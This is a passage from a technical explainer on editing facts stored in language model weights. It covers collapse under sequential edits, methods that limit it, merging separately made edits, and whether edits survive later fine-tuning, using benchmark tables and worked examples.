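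Two further experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest what causes the difference. In one, they limited LoRA to rank-one changes, the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. After one pass through the documents, the implanted beliefs were much weaker than without this limit, but after ten passes they were strong. LoRA can spread such changes over more matrices than AlphaEdit modifies, but a weight change evidently doesn't need a complicated form to implant a fact deeply.

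In the other, they replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. The model did about as well on direct questions but much worse when it had to use the fact in other tasks. An editor that searches for a value using one sentence with a few random openings relies on even less varied text.

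## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits?

Facts keep changing, so someone who patches a language model's knowledge has to keep editing a model that already contains earlier edits. Researchers call this sequential editing. Firefox, which is also patched repeatedly, took in more than 97,000 changes in under six years and still works, although some of them introduced bugs.

With ROME, MEMIT and many of their successors, sequential editing eventually ruins the model. Earlier edits stop working and new ones fail. The model also loses abilities unrelated to the edited facts, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one. In editing papers, "collapse" means this severe loss of general abilities.

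### The first reports

Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single ROME edit could be enough to wreck a model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced part of the problem to ROME's published code. ROME's formula uses the edited key $k_*$ in several places. In some of them, the code used the average key over random openings, and in others it used the key $k_o$ from the prompt alone. ROME divides by a number that sets the size of the weight change, and this number then becomes

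$$(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_o$$

This number is always positive if both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero if they differ, and dividing by it then produces a very large weight change. In the earlier two-number example, it was 1.25. If the prompt alone gave the key $(1, -0.2)$, it would be 0.05, and closing the same gap would take a change 25 times as large. Using one key throughout prevents this, which is why later comparisons often use a corrected version of ROME.

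The correction doesn't stop damage from building up over many edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long series of edits with ROME and MEMIT in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. The models at first lost earlier edits and other abilities slowly, then suddenly lost nearly all of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared more editors in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* and found that general test scores stayed mostly stable for only a few dozen edits. The drop to about 10% on QAEdit after 1,000 edits fits this pattern.

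### How many edits can a model take?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100. They also tested the model on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The edits and the GLUE scores both held up for about ten rounds, then declined quickly, and by the twentieth round almost nothing was left of either. In a longer series, AlphaEdit kept the model working for longer, but the model had still collapsed completely after 8,000 edits.

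CounterFact's lenient rule can hide a collapse because it only checks which of two answers is more likely. A model that has lost all its knowledge would still score about 50% on both efficacy and specificity. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B had an efficacy of 62.3% and a specificity of 48.1%, which doesn't show that the model was still usable. On zsRE, where the model has to predict the right words, its efficacy was 0.08%.

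The number of separate weight changes seems to matter more than the number of facts edited. Nearly all of Suresh and Hariharan's 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B worked, but they were made in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 20 times. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports much worse results when AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to the same model one at a time. Efficacy was 50.1% under the lenient rule and zero when the new answer had to be the model's top prediction. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 96.5% to 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

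The limit depends on the model and the dataset, however. In the same tests, GPT-J still gave the new answer 95.7% of the time after 5,000 single AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact. Llama 3 8B also survived 2,000 single edits when they came from zsRE. In *ALOE*'s tests, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all efficacy on two Llama models over a long series of CounterFact edits, but still worked on Qwen3-8B. However, ROME's edits also changed at least four-fifths of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated prompts.

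### Why the damage builds up

A ROME edit changes the matrix's output for nearly every other key, including the keys of earlier edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that keys for different facts usually overlap to some extent, because models store many facts in shared directions. Also, if each key has 6,400 numbers, at most 6,400 keys can be mutually perpendicular, so some keys must overlap in any longer series of edits.

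Overlapping edits can also push the weights repeatedly in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues tracked one edited matrix in GPT-J through 10,000 MEMIT edits. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rose from 105.5 to 20,947, so the original weights became a tiny part of the matrix.

Even AlphaEdit disturbs existing keys slightly with each edit, because it treats little-used directions as empty. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this disturbance over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and found that it kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

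AlphaEdit protects earlier edits in a way that other editors can adopt. This protection also helps preserve general abilities, but it was unclear why. Liu and colleagues proved that protecting the keys of earlier edits makes the total weight change smaller, provided that the edits don't pull against each other. A new edit then avoids directions that earlier edits have already pushed.

Making every edit more cautious works less well. Doubling the weight that MEMIT gives to old keys, or protecting random keys instead of those of earlier edits, slowed the growth of the model's weights, but fewer edits succeeded.

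### Damage to the strongest directions

Zhang and colleagues looked at which parts of a matrix the edits damage. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by its strength $\sigma_i$ (a singular value), and outputs the result along a direction $u_i$. The dominant parts are those with the largest $\sigma_i$.

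Much of Llama 3 8B's general ability seems to lie in the strongest directions of its MLP matrices. When the researchers rebuilt these matrices from just enough of the strongest directions to cover 5% of the total strength, the model recovered about 62.6% of its GLUE performance. They then added the same amount of random noise to different groups of directions. Performance fell sharply when the noise was in the strongest groups but barely changed when it was in the weakest.

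Over the 2,000 MEMIT edits, the dominant directions gradually turned until they were almost perpendicular to their original positions. This is consistent with the collapse but doesn't show what caused it. The GLUE scores began to fall after the tenth round, but the dominant part of the matrix as a whole changed sharply only after about the fifteenth. Fast-growing weights could also explain the turning, because once the accumulated edits are much larger than the original matrix, they determine the strongest directions of the edited matrix.

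The researchers' remedy, REVIVE, is better evidence. It takes the weight change from any editor and removes every part that reads from or writes to a dominant direction of the original matrix. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. The CounterFact scores use the lenient rule.

| Editor | CounterFact paraphrases (%) | CounterFact specificity (%) | zsRE efficacy (%) |
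|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 |

Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance. But REVIVE also limited the norm of the GPT-J matrix to 163.5, so we can't tell from its success whether the direction or the size of the changes matters more. The noise experiment suggests that direction matters even when size is equal. Specificity is still far below the unedited model's 89.7%, so the edits damaged neighbouring facts even though REVIVE prevented collapse.

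*Geometry-Aware Regularization* identifies another weakness, which is that editors usually protect old keys equally strongly during every edit. For a single edit, MEMIT makes only a share of the intended change to the matrix's output:

$$\text{share} = \frac{E}{1+E}, \qquad E = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{\lambda}$$

In the two-number example, $E$ is 1.25 and the share is 0.56, so MEMIT raised the first output from 1 to only 2.11 instead of 3. With $\lambda$ fixed, an edit in common directions gets a small share and may fail, while one in rare directions gets a large share and does more damage. The paper's editor, GEdit, adjusts $\lambda$ for each edit so that they all get the same share. It also keeps edits out of the directions that ordinary keys use most.

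After 5,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, GEdit's efficacy was 96.4% under the strict rule, while AlphaEdit had collapsed. But GEdit's specificity under the lenient rule fell from 89.6% to 66.5%, about the same loss as with REVIVE.

### Is collapse inevitable?

MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts in one batch shows that a model has room for that many edits. The trouble comes from making them one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al., November 2026) showed that an editor can receive facts one at a time and still arrive at the weights a single batch would have produced.

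Their method keeps two running totals for each edited matrix. The first, $A$, starts as the usual record of keys from ordinary text, and each edit adds its own key to it in the form $kk^{\top}$. The second, $B$, starts at zero. Each edit adds $rk^{\top}$ to it, where $r$ is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the original matrix returns. After $t$ edits, the new matrix is

$$W_t = W_0 + B_t A_t^{-1}$$

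where $W_0$ is the original matrix. This is MEMIT's batch formula for one layer, with the sums over facts built up gradually. The totals stay the same size however many edits they include.

The researchers also give a rule for updating the current matrix directly. It computes what earlier edits already contribute to the output for the new key and corrects only the remaining gap. It makes the correction smaller in directions that earlier edits or ordinary text use heavily. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same result as the formula above.

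A matrix with a single entry shows why protecting earlier edits prevents runaway growth. Suppose ordinary text contributes 1 to the record of keys, and every edit has a key of 1 and a gap of 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ each time. An editor that protects them adds $1/(t+1)$ at edit $t$, because each edit adds 1 to its record of keys. The batch solution makes a total change of $t/(t+1)$ for $t$ edits.

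| Edits | Total change, ignoring earlier edits | Total change, protecting earlier edits | Total change, batch solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

Real edits don't all push the same way, so this is a worst case. Liu and colleagues proved that the same pattern limits growth in full-sized matrices:

$$\|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \begin{cases} \dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\; t & \text{ignoring earlier edits} \\[2ex] \dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t) & \text{protecting earlier edits} \\[2ex] \dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha} & \text{batch solution} \end{cases}$$

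$C_k$ and $C_r$ are the maximum sizes of keys and gaps, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly keys use the direction they use least.

The last limit is constant, but it may not be small, since real keys have almost no component in some directions and $\alpha$ can be tiny. The proof also treats $C_r$ as fixed, but in a model close to collapse, the gaps grow along with the weights, so the weights can grow explosively. With a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits. Accuracy on film reviews and the edits' success rate fell sharply at the same point.

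The guarantee depends on the keys and gaps staying fixed, so the editor has to keep the original model, take every key and gap from it, and treat each layer separately. MEMIT's usual layer-by-layer procedure breaks this condition, though in practice this may not matter much. With that procedure on Qwen3-8B, 89.7% of 10,000 sequential edits succeeded when the targets came from the original model, and 93.8% when they came from the edited one. The success rate for a single batch was 92.1%.

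### Ten thousand single edits to Qwen3-8B

Liu and colleagues tested their version of MEMIT by making 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one CounterFact fact at a time. The first three scores in the table count an answer only if it is the model's top prediction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Edits | Success (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Specificity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
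| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The model clearly didn't collapse. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the norms of the edited matrices rose by at most 25%. The drop in MMLU is probably too small to be meaningful. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, so the model may have got only four more questions wrong.

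The specificity scores are very low, but they are hard to interpret because the table starts at 1,000 edits and gives no score for the unedited model. By the same strict rule, unedited GPT-2 XL scores 10.6%, GPT-J 14.3% and Llama 3 8B 21.6%. The closest match to Qwen3-8B is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model in the same family, for which *BetaEdit* reports unedited scores between 13.9% and 15.0%. So editing does not cause most of the shortfall from 100%. If Qwen3-8B also starts at around 14%, it had lost about a fifth of its correct answers on neighbouring subjects after 1,000 edits and more than a third after 10,000.

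Other models seem to lose less. After 6,000 edits with the same method, specificity was 21.5% on Llama 3 8B, almost the same as without edits, and 12.5% on GPT-J. However, such scores miss many changes in what a model writes.

The success figures also depend on how the researchers compute the edited matrix. The 91.3% comes from rebuilding it from the original weights and the two totals. When they instead updated the current matrix with their fast rule, rounding errors accumulated, and success after 10,000 edits was only 81.2%. The fast version took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit.

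The more accurate version is more like rebuilding a program from its original source code and a full list of changes than patching it while it runs. Under the formula, an editor could also update the totals as corrections arrive and rebuild the matrix only when releasing a new model.

### Normalizing the edits

Some editors have survived far longer series of edits by a different route. UltraEdit (2025) doesn't search for a value that produces the new answer. It computes a gradient $v$, which shows how the matrix's output should change to make that answer more likely. It then normalizes each number in $v$ and in the key by subtracting that number's average over all edits so far and dividing by its standard deviation:

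$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{s_t}$$

The averages $m_t$ and standard deviations $s_t$ change with every batch. Finally, UltraEdit finds a weight change $\Delta$ that comes close to the desired outputs without being too large:

$$\text{minimize } \|\Delta H - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

The columns of $H$ are the keys, and the columns of $V$ are the output changes specified by the normalized gradients. An edit to Llama 3 8B takes 0.07 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

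In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why this works. They also built StableEdit, which extends UltraEdit by making some practice edits first, to get reliable averages, and by accounting for correlations between the numbers in the gradient during normalization. The table shows efficacy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata, or 20,000 from each of the other sets.

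| Editor | zsRE (%) | FEVER (%) | WikiBigEdit (%) | UltraEditBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 6.4 | 63.2 | 4.5 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 97.9 | 81.2 | 88.9 |

AlphaEdit's results again depend heavily on which facts it inserts. They also depend on the model. On Mistral-7B, both AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored zero on all four sets. UltraEdit and StableEdit kept Llama's GLUE scores close to their original level through 30,000 edits.

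Ma and colleagues attribute the stability to a feedback loop. Gradients from different edits share a component, such as a push towards the benchmark's style of answer, which would accumulate if every edit included it. Subtracting the average removes this component and leaves what is specific to each edit, so changes for unrelated facts are nearly perpendicular. These changes interfere little with one another and keep the model stable, so the averages remain accurate for the next edit.

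If this explanation is right, early edits should help later ones. The researchers compared the second half of a long series of edits with and without the first half, and the later edits worked better after the first half.

The theory limits the size of each weight change, but not the size of their sum. If $t$ perpendicular changes each have norm $U$, the norm of their sum is $U\sqrt{t}$. This norm grows without bound, though much more slowly than when an editor ignores earlier edits, in which case it can grow linearly with $t$.

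One experiment supports the theory less than Ma and colleagues suggest. When they removed normalization from StableEdit on Mistral-7B, efficacy on WikiBigEdit fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they call a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scores 39.1%, and the two models' generalization and specificity scores were just as close. So the edits seem to have had almost no effect, and the model didn't break down. Normalization also isn't enough by itself. Ma and colleagues list MEND and MALMEN among the editors that use it, yet both scored below 4% on zsRE in Llama.

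In their longest runs, Ma and colleagues made 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit and 2 million from UltraEditBench. After the 500,000 edits, StableEdit's efficacy on Llama was 72.4%, down from 81.2% after 17,000, and UltraEdit's was 69.0%. Each step handled 100 facts, so the weights changed 5,000 times, half as many as in Liu and colleagues' test with 10,000 single edits. Specificity rose from 38.9% before editing to 53.8%. This score would not have changed if editing had left unrelated answers alone, so the model probably learned how the benchmark words its answers, or facts that helped with the unrelated questions.

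### Problems that remain

Preventing collapse doesn't make individual edits work any better on paraphrased prompts. After the first 1,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.8% of the original prompts but only 54.4% of paraphrases. The thousands of later edits can't have caused that gap, which was about as wide at the end.

Editing hardly improves a model's answers about the logical consequences of the edited facts, either. After 20,000 StableEdit edits from WikiBigEdit, Mistral-7B's efficacy had about doubled. But it scored 37.2% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, compared with 29.9% for the version without normalization, whose edits had almost no effect.

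The batch-equivalent method also has trouble with facts that change twice. Suppose an editor changes the Space Needle's location to Paris and a year later to Rome. The second edit does not replace the first, as a new line of source code would. Both edits have the same key and count equally in the two totals, so the formula's target is halfway between the values for Paris and Rome. To avoid this, the editor would have to store the key and gap from the Paris edit and subtract them from the totals before adding Rome.

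## Can weight changes made separately be combined in one model?

Two programmers at the railway can work on separate copies of the booking program and combine their changes afterwards. If one raises the child age limit to 15 and the other lowers it to 11, both have changed the line `if age <= 12`, so a version-control tool such as Git reports a conflict and somebody has to choose. If they changed different lines, Git combines their work without a warning, even when the result is wrong. For example, one programmer might switch `child_fare` from pounds to pence while the other writes a new ticket type that treats it as pounds. The programmers have to rely on the program's tests to catch such errors.

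You can combine two weight changes by adding them, but this always produces a model, even when the changes conflict, so a conflict can go unnoticed. Flagging overlaps as Git does wouldn't help much, because a ROME edit alters nearly every entry of a matrix. Almost any two edits to the same matrix would overlap.

### Adding two edits

The earlier example with two-number keys shows what can go wrong. The matrix starts as the identity, and the key $(1,0)$ is four times as common as $(0,1)$. Suppose Ana makes the edit from before, so that the key $k_A = (1,1)$ returns $(3,1)$. Ben works on his own copy of the original matrix and wants $k_B = (1,-1)$ to return $(1,1)$. ROME's formula gives them these changes:

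$$\Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each edit works alone, but adding the two together damages both. As before, disturbance is the sum of the squared shifts for the two ordinary keys, with the common key's squared shift counted four times.

| Change to the matrix | Output for Ana's key; target $(3,1)$ | Output for Ben's key; target $(1,1)$ | Disturbance |
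|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's edit | $(3,\,1)$ | $(-0.2,\,-1)$ | 3.2 |
| Ben's edit | $(1,\,-0.2)$ | $(1,\,1)$ | 3.2 |
| Both edits added | $(3,\,-0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\,1)$ | 6.4 |
| One edit computed for both | $(3,\,1)$ | $(1,\,1)$ | 10 |

The clash is easy to miss because the two keys are at right angles and the edits change different entries, Ana's in the top row and Ben's in the bottom. A tool that compared the matrices entry by entry would have approved this merge.

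What matters is how the keys overlap once $C$ has weighted them:

$$k_B^{\top}C^{-1}k_A = 1 \times 0.25 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 \times 1 = -0.75$$

Dividing by 1.25, the number that scales Ben's edit, gives −0.6. Ben's edit was meant to add $(0,2)$ to the output for his key, so it adds −0.6 times that, or $(0,-1.2)$, to the output for Ana's key.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu and colleagues derive this coefficient for any series of ROME edits and explain it geometrically. Dividing each direction by the square root of its frequency turns the keys into $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$, which are no longer at right angles. Two edits interfere unless their keys are perpendicular after this rescaling. In the six model families the researchers examined, the coefficients for pairs of facts clustered around zero, with a minority of much larger values. The coefficients were closer to zero in larger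 models. Most pairs of edits should therefore interfere only slightly, but some will interfere severely.

Ana and Ben can avoid the clash by computing one edit for both keys:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This meets both targets, but the two keys now determine every entry of the matrix. ROME can't adjust any of them to protect the common key, so the disturbance rises to 10. A real matrix whose keys have 6,400 numbers has room for many more edits, though each one uses up some of that room.

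### When editors can't share their edits

Whoever computes one edit for everybody needs all the keys and targets. But hospitals or banks that want to correct a shared model may not be allowed to hand over their lists of corrections.

With MEMIT, a central server can get the joint result without seeing the corrections themselves. Each client $i$ sends its weight change $\Delta_i$ and a summary of its keys, $K_iK_i^{\top}$. For a single layer, the server can then undo the last step of each client's calculation, add up what remains, and redo that step once for everybody:

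$$\Delta_i\,(K_iK_i^{\top} + \lambda C) = R_iK_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta = \Big(\sum_i R_iK_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i K_iK_i^{\top} + \lambda C\Big)^{-1}$$

The second formula is MEMIT's solution for one large batch. It uses the same sums that Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent method keeps as running totals, but here each client holds part of them. *CollabEdit* (2024) introduced this way of merging edits.

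The merging rule has to match the editing method. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) divided 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL among ten clients, each using AlphaEdit, and merged the results with CollabEdit's rule. Efficacy was 79.7% and specificity 60.2%, compared with 97.1% and 64.4% when one editor made all the edits. The losses grew with the number of clients. Each client had kept its change within the little-used directions that AlphaEdit allows, but the merging rule moved up to 14% of the combined change outside them.

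Sugawara and Okada then derived a rule that fits AlphaEdit. For a single layer, the rule gives exactly the same result as joint editing, and it came close in practice when clients edited five layers. Each client has to send 819 megabytes per round for GPT-2 XL, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

Even an exact merge can't resolve conflicting edits. If one hospital sets a drug's maximum dose to 40 milligrams and another sets it to 60, the formula fits a value between the two targets, as it does when one fact changes twice, and the merged model may give neither answer. Git would flag the conflict for a person to resolve. *CollabEdit* discusses such conflicts and also warns that many clients submitting the same correction can weaken other edits.

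### Several facts about one person

Edits about one subject share a key in ROME and MEMIT, so they can clash in this way without contradicting each other.

CounterFact rarely tests multiple edits about the same subject, as it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark called S2RKE with about 22,000 edits to 4,500 subjects, an average of 4.9 each. They compared edits about one subject with the same number of edits about different subjects, using six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B.

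ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and knowledge-neuron edits were hardly affected, but they usually worked less well to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. In another test, the first edit's score fell considerably even though only the last edit in the series shared its subject. Increasing the number of MEMIT edits per subject in GPT-J lowered efficacy and generalization but did not change specificity or perplexity, so the usual checks for side effects would miss the problem.

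Making the edits in one batch doesn't solve the problem. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) collected 100 false facts about one person, John Smith, such as the name of his doctoral adviser, then assigned the same facts to 100 different people. The table shows efficacy when each set of 100 was inserted together.

| Model | MEMIT, 100 people (%) | MEMIT, one person (%) | MEMIT-Merge, one person (%) |
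|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |

Even two new facts about one person sharply reduced MEMIT's efficacy, and with ten it was below 50%. The researchers also tried putting the relation before the name, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is". This makes the keys less similar, because the words before the name affect them, and more of the edits then worked. That supports the explanation that shared keys cause the failures.

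MEMIT-Merge needs all of a person's new facts at once because it searches for a single value. If one team edits John Smith's employer and another edits his nationality, MEMIT-Merge can't combine the two edits.

### Merging fine-tuned models

People also merge models that they have fine-tuned for different tasks, and there plain addition works surprisingly well. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the original weights $\theta_0$ from the fine-tuned weights $\theta_t$ to get a "task vector" $\tau_t$. They then add several of these to the original model:

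$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t$$

They choose the scale $\lambda$ by testing the merged model on held-out examples.

Their main test used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and eight tasks such as recognizing traffic signs, satellite photos and handwritten digits. Merging two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. The researchers also tested subtraction by training GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

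Task vectors are usually close to perpendicular, which might seem to explain why they can be added. But Ana's and Ben's weight changes are exactly perpendicular and still clash. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, instead define the condition by what the model does. They call it weight disentanglement:

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } t \\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

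Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and each $\alpha_t$ scales one task vector. On a photo of a traffic sign, the merged model should behave like a model with only the traffic-sign vector added. Ana's and Ben's edits fail this test because Ana's key returns $(3,1)$ with her edit alone and $(3,-0.2)$ with both.

The researchers measured how often merging changed a CLIP model's prediction on pairs of tasks. It rarely did when the added changes were small, but did so more often as they grew. Models with random weights lacked this resistance to interference, so it comes from the original training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds that it can also depend on how people make the task vectors. In one such method, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of the model, in which the effects of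 separate weight changes add up. With eight tasks, this raised the share of accuracy kept after merging from 76.5% to 85.4% in the smallest model and from 88.8% to 93.5% in the largest. Linearity can't rule out interference, however, because the two-number matrix is also linear.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, looked for conflicts in individual weights. Suppose three models change one weight by +0.6, −0.4 and +0.01. Their average is only 0.07, so neither of the models that rely on this weight gets the change it needs. TIES-Merging takes three steps:

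1. It keeps the largest changes in each model, usually the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the +0.01.
2. For each weight, it picks the sign with the larger total. Here 0.6 outweighs 0.4, so the sign is positive.
3. It averages only the changes with that sign, which leaves +0.6.

The method discards the −0.4 change that one model needed, whereas Git would ask a person to choose between the conflicting changes. The table shows average accuracy on seven language tasks for the T5 models and on eight image tasks for the ViT models, which are versions of CLIP.

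| Model | Separate models (%) | One model trained on all tasks (%) | Averaged weights (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | TIES-Merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

One model trained on all the tasks does about as well as the separate models, so the tasks fit in one set of weights and the losses come from making the changes separately. In a separate experiment on eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues took the signs of the weight changes from a jointly trained model instead of choosing them by size. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the joint model's 73.1%. Most of the loss in that experiment therefore came from picking the wrong signs, but finding the right ones required the joint training that merging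 is supposed to avoid.

Yadav and colleagues found some sign conflicts when merging only two models, and the share of weights with conflicts grew as they merged more, up to eleven. With two tasks, both task arithmetic and TIES-Merging kept nearly all of the separate models' accuracy. Both lost more accuracy as the number of tasks grew, but task arithmetic declined faster.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merged language models get better at predicting text as more specialist models are added. This need not contradict the previous result, which measures something different. A new specialist can improve the merged model overall while the model falls further behind each specialist in its own field. The overall gains also shrink roughly as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of specialists, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

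None of these merging experiments combined edits to single facts. Traffic signs and satellite photos are very different inputs, whereas two facts about one person may produce the same key. A merged model that keeps 91% of the accuracy on a set of tasks may also still lose a particular correction.

### Do edits survive later changes?

A company that edits a model may later fine-tune it for a new task or compress it to save memory. Both steps change weights throughout the model, though they aren't meant to affect the edited facts.

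In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them, mostly on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The table shows how often 1,000 edits from zsRE worked before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, can change all the original weights.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
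|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA. That's true on average, but full fine-tuning removed almost none of the edits in GPT-J and most of them in Llama 2.

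Some of the loss may be due to answer format, since a model trained on multiple-choice questions may stop writing answers the way zsRE requires. Format can't explain all of it, because CounterFact, which compares two answers, also showed a large loss. AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 2 fell from 99.1% to 52.4% after LoRA fine-tuning. Unedited models usually score around 20% on this test, so the old answers had only partly returned. In one example, an edit had changed an artist's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

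The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because fine-tuning can freely overwrite the little-used directions that hold them. This is doubtful for ordinary gradient descent, which changes a matrix only along the keys that occur in the training text and so should barely change directions those keys hardly use. But LoRA and modern optimizers don't follow the gradient that closely, and fine-tuning can also disrupt an edit by changing other layers.

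It would help to know which layers fine-tuning should leave alone. Cheng and colleagues report that after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, efficacy was 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers and 90.6% when they fine-tuned all layers. This would be very surprising, but the 90.6% may come from the wrong model. In the paper's main results, 90.6% is the score for GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and the matching score for Llama 2 is 56.9%. If 56.9% is the right figure, fine-tuning all layers does the most damage to the edits, as one would expect.

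Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing the edited layers protects edits. They inserted 50 false facts into GPT-2 XL and tracked them alongside 100 facts already stored in the model. Later fine-tuning usually erased more of the edited facts than of the original ones. When the researchers trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, far above the edit, both kinds of fact survived equally well. When they trained five layers at a time, the edited facts survived least well when those layers were centred on the edited one. Freezing the edited layers only works if whoever fine-tunes the model knows which layers were edited.

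ROME's edits also survived best when the later training used sentences in CounterFact's format about different facts. After training on web text, film reviews or instructions, they survived less well than most other editors' edits.

The order of changes can also matter. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case about biological and cyber weapons. The table shows how often MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B worked in the better and the worse order, with rates calculated from the paper's error scores. Pruning set a quarter of the weights to zero, and quantization stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

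| Combined with | Better order (%) | Worse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
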